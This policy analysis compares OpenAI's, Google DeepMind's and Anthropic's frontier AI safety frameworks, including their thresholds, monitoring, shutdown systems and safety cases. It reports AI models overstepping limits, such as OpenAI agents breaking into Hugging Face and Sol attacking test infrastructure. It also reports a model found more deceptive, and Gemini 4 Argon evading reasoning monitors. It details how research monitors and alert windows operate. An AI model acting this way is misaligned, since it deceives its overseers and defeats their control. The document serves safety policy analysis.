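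California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general alleges in the lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The incidents may vary greatly in seriousness, but if the count is even roughly right, OpenAI's problems with research and internal use go beyond one badly contained test.

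### The changes of August 2026

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company said the new safety measures were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face and that it was tightening its standards as models became more capable. It also acknowledged that developing and testing models inside the company was becoming riskier.

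OpenAI changed its practice before it had a new document. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well) on models meant for release.

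The new monitoring system works in four steps:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, that it produces.
2. Automated investigators look into anything suspicious, including the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
3. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

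OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. Since 7 August, OpenAI has also required it for any use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

These rules close much of the gap in scope because they apply during research whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model. But they depend on OpenAI recognising that a model is as capable as Sol. An agent might also have up to an hour to do damage before anyone stops it.

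OpenAI had not yet replaced version 2 of the framework when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September. Some training and evaluation of Astra had continued because this work met the tougher security standard. OpenAI explained its safeguards for critical capabilities in the same post as the rating, and these may have satisfied the rule about halting development until such safeguards existed. However, the framework had no Critical standard that outsiders could compare the safeguards with, and OpenAI wrote the new requirements while it was deciding what to do with the model.

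### Safety cases before further training

In its guidelines of 28 September, OpenAI says it wants evidence from developers before further frontier training. It hopes this evidence will eventually amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument like those that aviation and nuclear power companies use. It accepts that AI developers cannot yet match the rigour of safety cases in those industries, partly because models can behave unexpectedly at each new level of capability.

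The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed safeguards. To improve alignment, developers would check training tasks for loopholes that reward a model for cheating. They would hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, to avoid teaching it to evade monitors that read that reasoning. To contain the model, they would repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, using models from the training run to look for weaknesses. They would also keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

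Several senior leaders would review each safety case, and each could veto the training run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Research leaders would answer for safety in their performance reviews. Training would stop automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

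The vetoes are a change from version 2, under which the Safety Advisory Group can only advise, but only senior managers have one. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give one to the board and to technical staff. He welcomes the guidelines but doubts that they would be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known risks, and thinks developers should count an attempt at harmful behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it.

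OpenAI soon cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons outside the Tracked Categories. Tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision normal because the model would not have been good for users. The cancellation is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than if OpenAI had held back a model that customers would have liked.

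### From research to release

The September guidelines cover only training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's approach to the rest of a model's life cycle. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may also carry out a review.

OpenAI concentrates on different protections at each stage:

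- During research, it contains the model. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that frontier training environments no longer connect to the live internet, and that several layers of isolation surround them.
- During internal deployment, employees can give the model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and company infrastructure. Isolation is less useful here, so OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment, on blocking dangerous actions and on live monitoring.
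- After release, it has to protect against both misuse and misalignment on a much larger scale.

OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers do not have to build a separate shutdown mechanism for each project. This makes stopping much faster, but a person or another system still has to notice the problem and give the order.

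Outside assessors will examine some of these claims. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will assess whether training encouraged such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

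thezvi thinks OpenAI chose good assessors, but points out that Altman had promised them the same access as employees, which the agreements do not provide. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

Judging by its public announcements, OpenAI has not yet combined these practices in a new framework. Its *Safety* news page lists no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, and version 2 appears to remain in force. Version 2 does not mention the vetoes on training, the reviews between stages or the monitoring of research, and it still states that OpenAI has no models with Critical capability.

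## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind builds its framework around descriptions of dangerous abilities, but it leaves itself more room to choose how to respond when a model has one of them. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for machine learning research and misalignment.

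### Critical Capability Levels

According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company sets a Critical Capability Level (CCL) by working out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then identifying the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do this.

Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) describe only what a model could do without safeguards, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 label indicates roughly how Anthropic protects a model. Google DeepMind can therefore announce that a model has reached the CCL for cyberattacks without saying how it protects the model. The same model may be below the CCL for biological weapons, and each danger may need different safeguards.

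Google DeepMind says it cannot always predict which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier, so it may choose them only when a model reaches a CCL. Anthropic dropped its lists of future controls for much the same reason. The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell beforehand how Google DeepMind will respond when a model reaches a CCL.

Version 3.1 also has Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for harm that would be significant but not severe. Of the two so far, one covers CBRN weapons and the other covers a model's ability to understand its own situation and evade basic oversight.

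### From risk identification to release

Google DeepMind first uses its own expertise and outside research to consider what harm its models could do. For each of the four areas, it has written specific scenarios in which that harm could happen.

Google DeepMind then assesses the risk before mitigation, which it calls inherent risk. It must fully assess a new frontier model against the CCLs and TCLs before the model's first release outside Google, but it can skip this for a small, private release if its reviewers accept the risk. After later rounds of training, staff check whether the model has improved materially. They repeat the full assessment only if it has and the improvement could undermine the company's earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

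The main tests are early-warning evaluations, which measure how close a model is to a CCL. Testers try to give the model suitable software tools and enough computing power to show what people could build with it. Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, to warn that the model could reach the CCL before the next full assessment. Anthropic's old sixfold buffer had the same purpose, but Google DeepMind gives no figure for its margin.

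For AI research, Google DeepMind can also look at how much its models have sped up its own work. It reasons that other groups are unlikely to put much more effort into using models this way than it does. Evidence from real work is probably better than a test score, although it is available only once the acceleration has begun.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind prepares a response plan, which usually means adding safeguards. These are security mitigations, which protect the weights from theft or tampering, and deployment mitigations, which include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and checking who the users are. If the company finds that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold instead. That makes sense if the first threshold was too cautious, but a company in a hurry could also move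 the threshold to dismiss a warning.

Next comes the residual risk assessment, an estimate of how much danger remains with the safeguards in place. A model that has reached a CCL also needs a safety case. For a model that could help hackers, Google DeepMind might argue that:

- the model refuses harmful requests and withstands jailbreaks in tests;
- only a small group will have access;
- few people have tried to misuse similar models; and
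- another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

The last argument is the most troubling because, if two companies release poorly protected models, each can point to the other and conclude that its own release adds little risk. Anthropic's board must approve any decision that depends heavily on this reasoning, whereas Google DeepMind treats it as one ordinary consideration among several.

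Finally, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind does not say who this is, and the framework's governance section is a single paragraph that refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on the newsletter site Frontier Risk, welcomes the update overall but calls this section thin and notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. After release, the company can revise the safety case if new evidence emerges, and material revisions go back to the reviewers.

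The reviewers must approve different uses of a model depending on the type of risk. For misuse, they must approve only external releases, so Google's own staff can use a model with dangerous cyber abilities before its misuse safeguards are ready. For AI research and misalignment, they must also approve high-risk internal uses, such as automating machine learning research or building Google's security infrastructure. Google needs adequate security to continue developing a model, but it does not have to establish that the deployment safeguards work.

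The internal review applies once a model reaches a threshold, but the only full assessment with a fixed deadline comes before external release. Staff could therefore give a model high-risk work before anyone had fully tested it. Google DeepMind says it applies its process to various checkpoints during development, which reduces this danger, but it does so only "as appropriate". Its deployment rules also do not clearly cover a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

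### What each version changed

In May 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented version 1 as preparation for risks beyond those of the models then available. Version 1 had critical capability levels (CCLs) for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, and a range of possible safeguards. It was a starting point, but the range of safeguards gave little guidance on how much protection a particular danger required.

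Version 2, in February 2025, addressed this by recommending a security level for each CCL, to show where theft of the model weights would matter most (Google DeepMind, 2025). It also made the procedure for deployment safeguards more consistent and covered deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Rules against misuse would not have been enough for this problem, because the danger comes from the model itself. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in an online collection of AI laws and policies, lists detection and monitoring as the approach to it.

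Version 3 followed in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained three of its main changes:

- A new CCL covered models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion five months earlier.
- The rules for models that speed up AI research now also dealt with misalignment, since developers would probably use such models to build and run other AI systems.
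- Safety case reviews now covered large internal deployments of those research models, because they could cause harm without ever reaching the public.

The company also narrowed its CCLs to the threats that needed the strictest treatment. This left less severe threats without a threshold of their own, and version 3.1 added TCLs to identify some of them earlier.

Version 3.1 also changed how the framework treats misalignment. In version 3, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had two illustrative levels for this danger but no rules for accepting the risk. At the first level, the company could not rule out that a model without extra safeguards would seriously undermine human control. At the second, it could not rule this out even if people monitored the model's written reasoning. Version 3.1 made the first level a TCL, and Google DeepMind must now periodically assess any model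 that reaches it. It dropped the second level, leaving no separate threshold for a model that can get past monitoring of its reasoning.

The other main addition was Security Level 2+, which replaced RAND's SL2 as the recommendation for the three misuse CCLs. It adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Anthropic, by contrast, had reduced the protection it required against insiders in May 2025. Google DeepMind says the extra measures "may include" a dedicated insider-risk team, checks for tampering with training data, attack exercises that imitate advanced hackers, and staff ready to respond at any hour. Because these are only examples, two companies could both claim Security Level 2+ and have different defences.

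### Commitments, recommendations and exploratory parts

Google DeepMind presents some parts of version 3.1 as things it will do, and others as advice or early research.

| Status | Parts of version 3.1 |
|---|---|
| Commitment | Assess a new frontier model before its first general release; review the remaining risk before releasing a model at a CCL or TCL; prepare a safety case for a model at a CCL; review the framework at least once a year |
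| Recommendation | Security Level 2+ for the misuse CCLs; SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress; SL4 for models that can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost |
| Exploratory | The CCL for harmful manipulation |
| Aim | Share information with governments if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

Security is the weakest of the main requirements. Google DeepMind must find that its protection of a model's weights is adequate, but that protection doesn't have to reach the recommended level. The company can decide that its security is adequate because it matches the protection of similar models elsewhere, or conclude that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The RAND security levels are also less exact than they appear, because Google DeepMind adopts their goals and principles but not the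 specific measures that RAND lists.

The whole framework is also open to revision, and Google DeepMind admits that its risk assessments involve subjective judgement. An outside auditor could check whether a review took place before a release, but would find it much harder to check whether the reviewers were right to call the risk acceptable, because the company gives no number or fixed test for acceptable risk.

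### Can one company's security protect the public?

Google DeepMind argues that some protections benefit society much less if only one company adopts them. It says its security recommendations will be effective only if the entire frontier AI field follows them, and it especially stresses this for SL4, the highest level it recommends.

If five companies had equally dangerous models, and each had an independent 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one model would be stolen would be about 67%. If one company improved its security enough to cut its own risk to 2%, the overall chance would fall only to about 60%. If all five did the same, it would fall to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why one careful company can spend heavily on security and make little difference to the overall risk. The benefit could be smaller still if thieves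 who fail at the well-guarded company try the others.

The argument depends on the models being equally dangerous. If only the careful company has a model with the dangerous ability, improving its security cuts the risk from 20% to 2%, and its rivals' poor security hardly matters. Strong security is therefore most valuable to the public while a company is ahead and will be the first to reach a new threshold. The benefit shrinks as rivals catch up, although that may take long enough for defenders to prepare.

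Good security also prevents some harms even when a rival is careless. Google DeepMind notes that good security can stop a model from stealing its own weights and escaping. Even if another company's model escaped, two escaped models could well be worse than one.

So the argument supports a common minimum for companies with similar models, but it is a weaker reason for the leading company to wait. Google DeepMind also wants all developers to raise their security together, yet it allows itself to treat the level that others provide as adequate. If every developer followed that rule, they could all stay at the current level, even if it was low.

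### The framework applied to Gemini 4

Version 3.1 was still the latest version Google DeepMind listed in late July 2026, and the company used its thresholds to assess Gemini 4 Argon that autumn. The assessment was much broader than the framework's older scope. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company still described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long section on loss of control, covering both the formal thresholds and the model's behaviour. The report also includes independent testing for CBRN threats, cyberattacks and manipulation.

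According to a summary quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was "approaching" the CCLs for cyberattacks and biological information and the TCL for evading oversight. It added safeguards in response. The framework requires a safety case when a model has reached a CCL and a response plan when it has only come close, so the word "approaching" leaves it unclear which rule applied. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra was easier to interpret, because OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model already had Critical abilities.

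Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of the AI research process from end to end. Some parts were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

thezvi found the presentation of the thresholds confusing and many of the test results hard to interpret. He also worries about the growing use of holistic assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then judges the overall picture. He thinks this works if the company has a strong safety culture, and fails if its leaders only want to look safe. So far the decisions of all three companies have seemed reasonable to him, but he complains that none of them will commit to anything.

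He also reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks. This is close to the danger Google DeepMind described in the level it dropped from version 3. However, the company takes care not to train the model against its monitors.

Google released Argon in stages. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that trusted cyber defenders and Google's internal teams were to receive it without cyber guardrails. This is compatible with the framework, which does not require misuse safeguards for internal use and counts a small, private release as less risky. For the outside defenders, safety depends heavily on Google choosing the right people and protecting their access. By mid-October, Google was offering Argon to developers, businesses and subscribers worldwide, according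 to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*.

Two weeks later, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 71% on a test of fixing software vulnerabilities, compared with Argon's 68%. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that Carbon would go first to selected cybersecurity experts and use the same layers of safeguards as Argon. Under the framework, Carbon counts as another version of the same model if its basic abilities come mainly from the same training run as Argon's. Google DeepMind would then have to repeat the full assessment only if it judged that Carbon's improvements could undermine its case for releasing Argon.

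## The capability thresholds compared, domain by domain

The three companies' thresholds are most alike for biological and chemical weapons. They differ more for AI research, and for each of cyberattacks, misalignment and manipulation, at least one company has no threshold. The table shortens the wording in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's framework and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's.

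| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons (CB-1): significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and use, weapons with catastrophic potential. Novel weapons (CB-2): can stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need | High: gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a regulated or new biological threat without human help when connected to equipment | CCL: gives people with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale. TCL: the same, but for significant harm. Both include nuclear and radiological threats |
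| Cyberattack | None | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically. Critical: does this for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | CCL: gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Automation of AI research | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, probably because of automation | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | CCL for acceleration: has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. CCL for automation: can do the work of any Google team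 that improves AI capabilities, at a similar cost |
| Loss of control or misalignment | People rely heavily on a system that could plausibly carry out sabotage and so make a later global catastrophe much more likely | None | TCL: understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind cannot rule out a serious loss of human control |
| Manipulation | None | None | Exploratory CCL: can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm at severe scale |

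### How much harm counts

Only OpenAI defines severe harm with figures, starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense, for dangers such as human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems. It gives a point of comparison only for novel weapons, which must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Google DeepMind distinguishes significant from severe harm but gives no figure for either. OpenAI would count an attack that killed 5,000 people as severe harm, but it is unclear whether the other two companies would put it in their top class.

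Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people from 0.1% to 0.2%. The attack would be severe, but the model adds only 100 expected deaths a year. The model would reach the CCL if "severe" describes the attack, but perhaps not if it describes the expected harm.

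### Biological and chemical weapons

All three companies have a threshold for models that could help people of modest ability build a known kind of weapon. OpenAI calls these people novices and assumes they have a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, so the two companies probably mean the same sort of person. Google DeepMind instead describes the attackers by their resources. Its description could include a skilled biologist with little money, whom OpenAI would not call a novice.

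The thresholds also differ in what an attacker must be able to do. OpenAI's High threshold requires that a novice could create the threat, while Anthropic's requires that the person could also use it. Growing a biological agent and releasing it effectively are separate problems, so a model that helped only with laboratory work could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. The difference may be smaller in practice because OpenAI's tests also cover release.

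OpenAI measures a model's help with weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. Anthropic no longer states a baseline for known weapons. For novel weapons, its baseline is a world with no AI models better than the best of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a company from concluding that a new model is below the threshold because last year's model was equally dangerous. Without a baseline for known weapons, Anthropic's result depends on what its staff understand by "significantly help".

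The thresholds for novel weapons differ more. Anthropic's threshold concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches it if the team can use the model to do everything from designing the agent to spreading it, without recruiting the one of a few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold if it enables an existing expert to develop a new threat comparable to the agents that the US Centers for Disease Control puts in its most dangerous class. A model that can help a leading virologist invent such a threat, but can't replace the virologist, might therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Anthropic's.

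OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that can produce a biological agent from start to finish by itself, even if the agent is known and regulated. Under Anthropic's policy, the same ability would count towards the lower threshold, because the weapon is not new. Google DeepMind has no higher level for novel weapons.

Chemical and nuclear weapons get less attention than biological ones. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests and uses the results as indicators for its whole biological and chemical category, so it could underrate a model that was unusually strong in chemistry. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a threshold for nuclear and radiological threats, though OpenAI studies them.

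These distinctions affect how the companies rate real models. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it did not reach CB-2. This is consistent with the policy, because a model can help a capable team without replacing the specialist it lacks. OpenAI might have rated the same model Critical if its help had been enough for an expert to develop a new threat. Anthropic similarly judged that the later Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts.

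OpenAI said in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. Google DeepMind's most recent finding was that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon was approaching the CCL for biological information.

### Cyberattack

OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by the tasks a model can do. A High model can automate attacks or the search for useful flaws. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit "zero-days" (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many hardened systems without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI does not specify an attacker or a baseline year for either level.

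Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares the harm attackers could do with the model to the harm they could do without generative AI, but does not say who the attackers are. This harm is closer to what the public cares about, but a tester can more easily check whether a model completed an attack than estimate it. If a model finds flaws automatically but defenders can use it to fix them before attackers strike, OpenAI would still rate it High, while Google DeepMind could conclude that it adds little expected harm.

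Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, so it does not specify the level of ability at which the company must restrict access to a model. Anthropic restricts access to dangerous cyber abilities anyway. It released Mythos 5 in two forms. The general version, Fable 5, has safeguards that block cybersecurity tasks, and only a small number of trusted partners receive the version without them. The company also assesses its models under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

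OpenAI has used its thresholds to rate several models. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. The system card for that model, GPT-5.3-Codex, described the rating as a precaution, which means that OpenAI applied the High rules without having established that the model had reached the level. OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High too. For Astra's Critical rating in September, OpenAI gave three main pieces of evidence:

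- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks.
- Because Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also discovered and used two zero-days along the way.
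- In assessments led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

This is strong evidence of ability, but OpenAI still had to judge whether the model met the threshold. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's public evidence covers a browser engine, a browser and an operating system. The threshold also requires the model to work without human intervention, but OpenAI does not say how much the experts helped during the assessments. OpenAI took the cautious view on both points.

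On 5 November, OpenAI gave a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical rating. The model specialises in finding and exploiting software flaws, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. The model also helped to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. These figures show that the model can help people find many flaws, but not what it could do alone.

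Google DeepMind said in autumn 2026 that Argon might be approaching its cyber CCL. On a plain reading, that CCL is closer to OpenAI's High threshold than to its Critical one, and OpenAI had begun treating models as High more than six months earlier. Argon may be less capable at cyberattacks than OpenAI's models, Google DeepMind's threshold may be higher than it looks, or the companies may test differently, and the two ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

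### Automation of AI research

These thresholds address the risk that a company's own models, rather than an outside attacker, will speed up AI development until its staff can no longer keep track of new dangers. The thresholds measure either how much research work a model can do or how fast AI progresses, and the first can rise much more than the second. For example, Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody claims that AI progress sped up by nearly that much.

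#### A worked example: progress at twice the pace

Suppose a developer's computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each used to grow threefold a year, together making a ninefold yearly increase in what Anthropic calls effective scale. Now AI doubles the pace of progress, so the developer makes two years' progress in one. Because each year's gain multiplies the last, the yearly increase becomes 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The developer keeps up this pace with the same staff and the same growth in computing power.

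| Threshold | Does the doubling cross it? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: doubled pace | Yes, if progress seems likely to accelerate further |
| Anthropic: replacement of all research staff | The doubling does not show this |
| OpenAI: High | Probably |
| OpenAI: Critical | Not on pace, if the old pace was that of 2024 |
| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Very probably, though the text has no figure |
| Google DeepMind: automation | The doubling does not show this |

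Anthropic compares the new pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. If both are ninefold a year, 81-fold (9 × 9) is exactly double. But if the fastest observed pace was 12-fold a year, doubling it requires 144-fold (12 × 12), so 81-fold falls short.

Anthropic also requires that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, which is true in this example, and that continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. The developer has therefore crossed the threshold if its pace is still rising. If the pace doubled once and then levelled off, there is a good case that the developer has not crossed it, even if it continues at the doubled pace for years, because Anthropic says it would not count a constant rate of progress.

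OpenAI's Critical level requires much more. The developer would have to improve its models five times as fast as in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in four weeks instead of about 20. At double the 2024 pace, it would take ten weeks. If progress in 2024 was ninefold a year, five times the pace would mean a 59,049-fold increase in a year.

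However, OpenAI measures from 2024, not from just before AI began to help. If the developer were already working two and a half times as fast as in 2024, a further doubling would bring it to five times its 2024 speed. OpenAI's wording implies that the model must have caused the improvement, but the framework gives no method for separating the model's contribution from that of new staff or chips. The developer could also reach Critical by building a superhuman research scientist, but a doubling would not prove that it had done so.

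The High level is harder to convert into a pace of progress because OpenAI defines it by the help each researcher receives, compared with 2024. If progress is proportional to research effort, doubling the pace takes twice the effort, roughly as if every researcher had gained one equally productive colleague. If progress rises only with the square root of effort, doubling the pace takes four times the effort, or three extra colleagues each. The developer has probably crossed the High threshold in either case, but OpenAI does not say how to make the calculation.

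Under Google DeepMind's framework, a doubling of the rate of progress would very probably count as "substantially accelerating from historical rates". But the company does not say how much acceleration is substantial, which years set the historical rate, or whether it means its own progress or the whole field's. Its wording also requires that people have already used the model to produce the acceleration, whereas Anthropic can judge that its threshold has been crossed based on what it expects.

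#### Anthropic's determination in November 2026

The example is close to what may be happening at Anthropic. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR found that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two, which closely matches Anthropic's definition of a doubling. According to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that the cause was AI. But it warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which are easy to grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

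In its August Risk Report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The uncertainty in such an estimate is surely greater than the gap between 1.97 and 2, so the number alone could hardly settle the dispute.

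Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, eight days before it announced that it had. There is good reason to let a company rely on what it expects from future models, as Anthropic did, because faster progress shows up in benchmarks only after the research that caused it, and a company that waits for them may act too late. But outsiders cannot check the forecasts, some of which Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, and the company did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish had promised a fuller analysis within weeks.

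The finding is about pace, and Anthropic does not think Mythos 5.2 is close to replacing its whole research staff. Anthropic's evidence on how much work a model could do has sometimes been thin. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher.

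With the same evidence and a similar 2024 baseline, OpenAI would be far below its Critical threshold for pace. Google DeepMind could plausibly say it had reached its CCL for acceleration, although it reported no significant acceleration of its own research when it assessed Argon.

### Loss of control and misalignment

The danger here is that the model itself causes the harm, so there is no human attacker and no baseline of other tools to compare it with. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how people use the model. A model meets it only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and if it has a moderate ability to pursue goals independently and conceal what it is doing. Anthropic thinks this is most likely to happen first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The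 same model could therefore cross the threshold at a company that lets it review training code, but not at one that uses it only to answer customers' questions.

Google DeepMind's TCL concerns the model's abilities, and the company classes the harm as significant, one step below severe. Anthropic's threshold concerns a much worse harm, a lasting increase in the odds of a global catastrophe, but a moderate ability to deceive is enough to meet it if the model also has the right access. Google DeepMind could not rule out that Argon was approaching the TCL.

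OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for this danger, only Research Categories. OpenAI does measure the behaviour, however. After the Hugging Face break-in, it gave models some of the hardest hacking tasks from that evaluation and watched whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. These results are useful, but the Preparedness Framework sets no limit on what percentage is acceptable. OpenAI also lists loss of control among the risk tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework.

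### Manipulation

Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind has a manipulation threshold. It measures the harm from misuse of the model against a baseline of a world without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

OpenAI's beta framework had a much more extreme Critical level for persuasion. thezvi recalls in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a model had to be able to produce content that could move almost anyone to act on a belief. A propaganda model that changed the votes of 2% of the people it spoke to would fall far short of that level, but it could swing a close election. Google DeepMind's threshold might cover such a model, depending on whether "substantially" describes the change in each person or in the population.

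thezvi was not persuaded by OpenAI's reasons for dropping the category. He accepted that society needs to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but did not think that this excused OpenAI from tracking it.

### Which thresholds could be translated

The thresholds for known biological and chemical weapons differ mostly in wording, so the companies could agree on a shared one without changing their views of the danger very much. It could describe a model that enables a person with an undergraduate science degree to make and use such a weapon, when that person could not have done so with the tools available before generative AI. OpenAI would have to add the use of the weapon, Google DeepMind would have to specify skill as well as resources, and Anthropic would have to restore a baseline. They would also need a common figure for the harm.

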